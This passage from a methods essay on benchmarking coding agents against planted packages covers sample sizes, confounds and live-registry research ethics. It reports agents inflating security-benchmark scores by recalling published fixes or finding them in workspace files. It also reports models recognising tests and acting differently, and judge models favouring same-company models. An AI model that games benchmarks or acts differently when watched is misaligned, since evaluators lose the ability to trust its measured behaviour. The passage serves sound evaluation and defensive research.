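A second experiment could test whether agents trust a package less when they believe an AI wrote it. The agents would get the same packages with documentation that says a person wrote the code, says an AI wrote it, or doesn't mention who wrote it. Half of the packages would be sound, and half would have a fault that a careful check would find.

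No published experiment seems to have tested how authorship labels affect agents' choice of packages, but related experiments have tested people and models acting as judges. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written passages 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels wrongly said a human had written them. Model judges showed a bias in the same direction, including with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels swayed people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models' judgements.

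Studies of whether people treat code differently when it is labelled as AI-written have had mixed results. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers checked code with that label about as thoroughly as other code but looked at it for up to 60% longer. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that an AI label didn't affect reviewers' opinions of identical code, while a label giving the author's seniority did.

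The unlabelled version is needed to interpret the results. In *Label Over Logic?*, average trust was 3.69 for comments attributed to a human, 2.93 for those attributed to an AI and 2.83 for those with no label. Comparison with the unlabelled comments shows that the gap between the first two scores is closer to a bonus for humans than a penalty for AI.

The labels also shouldn't name anyone. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that models largely agreed in their judgements of anonymous statements, but all gave lower scores when told the author was Chinese.

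The AI label is useful if it makes agents run more tests and find more faults without rejecting more sound packages, but it biases them if it makes them reject more sound packages.

### How many runs

Suppose an agent installs planted packages in 20% of runs and the researchers want to know whether a new hook cuts this to 10%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). For independent runs, the number needed in each arm, with and without the hook, is approximately

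n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm. Rarer failures take more runs to study, with about 430 per arm needed to detect a fall from 10% to 5% and about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

An agent that passes all 300 runs of a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

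Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Kraishan's 58.8% comes from 374 runs on 24 tasks, and its 95% interval is 45.7% to 71.2%, about as wide as 57 independent runs would give. Running 100 tasks twice each is therefore much better than running 10 tasks 20 times each. Using the same tasks in both arms also helps, because their difficulty partly cancels out.

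For each combination of harness and model, the test takes 200 runs with each of the four kinds of plant and 200 without it, or 1,600 in total. The label experiment has six conditions and takes another 1,200 runs.

### What can spoil the results

Models may already know the answers to benchmark tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Recall not reasoning*, reports that some agents got inflated scores on a security benchmark by remembering the published fixes or finding them in files left in the workspace. A new benchmark therefore needs newly written tasks, and some should stay private, because published tasks may end up in the next model's training data.

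Agents may also suspect that they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, models voiced this suspicion in 19% of hazardous single-answer tasks and 6% of longer ones where their reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, since an obvious hazard could cause both the suspicion and the caution.

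A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times it voices suspicion can miss cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which awareness of being tested changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. This awareness can make a model less careful, as when Mythos 5 decided that the real PyPI was part of a simulation. Using realistic projects with ordinary histories in tests reduces the problem but probably can't remove it.

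A fixed copy of the registry stops packages from appearing or vanishing during the study. The container's clock has to match the date of the copy, or a two-week-old package will look months old. Hosted models can change too. During Churilov's study, the service nominally running DeepSeek V3.2 identified itself as V4 Flash. Alternating between the arms, instead of finishing one before starting the other, keeps such a change from affecting only one of them.

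Model judges may make the same mistakes as the agents they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. With an average error correlation of r, k judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

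Evaluators can score most of the measures from installation logs and hidden tests, without using a model. Scoring reported doubt still requires a person or model to interpret what the agent wrote. In Kraishan's study, a model and a human agreed in 85.9% of cases on whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. That agreement is high enough to use a model's scores to compare large groups of runs, but people should check a sample.

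The test environment can also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In a medical benchmark, a tool reported that it had changed a patient's record when it had changed nothing, and the grader accepted the report as evidence of the change. Before testing agents, researchers should run a script that gives the right response to each task and confirm that it passes.

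### Research on live registries

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes an experiment that tried to find out how many real agents install packages under unregistered names. A closed copy can't be used to measure this. Researchers at an Israeli startup collected 8,265 documentation files that companies publish for AI agents and found that 120 of them contained package or domain names nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run.

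The first reply came within an hour from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes. These records are much better evidence of use by agents than Eriksen's download counts for react-codeshift.

The researchers ran their code on other people's machines without permission and collected information about those machines. The packages apparently did no damage, and registering the names kept attackers from using them, but empty packages would have protected the names just as well and been less intrusive. Researchers should ask the registries for their records of failed requests before trying a live experiment.

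Churilov chose not to register any of the names and to disclose the list privately before publishing. It leaked by accident a day later, which shows how easily such a plan can fail. Reporting was also harder than it should have been because npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders. The invented names printed in the latest version of the paper are all in npm scopes that already have owners, so outsiders can't register them.

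A benchmark with planted packages has the same problem, because its task files contain invented names that attackers could use. Its developers can publish the code and results but share the names only with the registries and verified researchers. If a name comes from a real company's documentation, the developers should tell the company first, since it can correct the file the same day.
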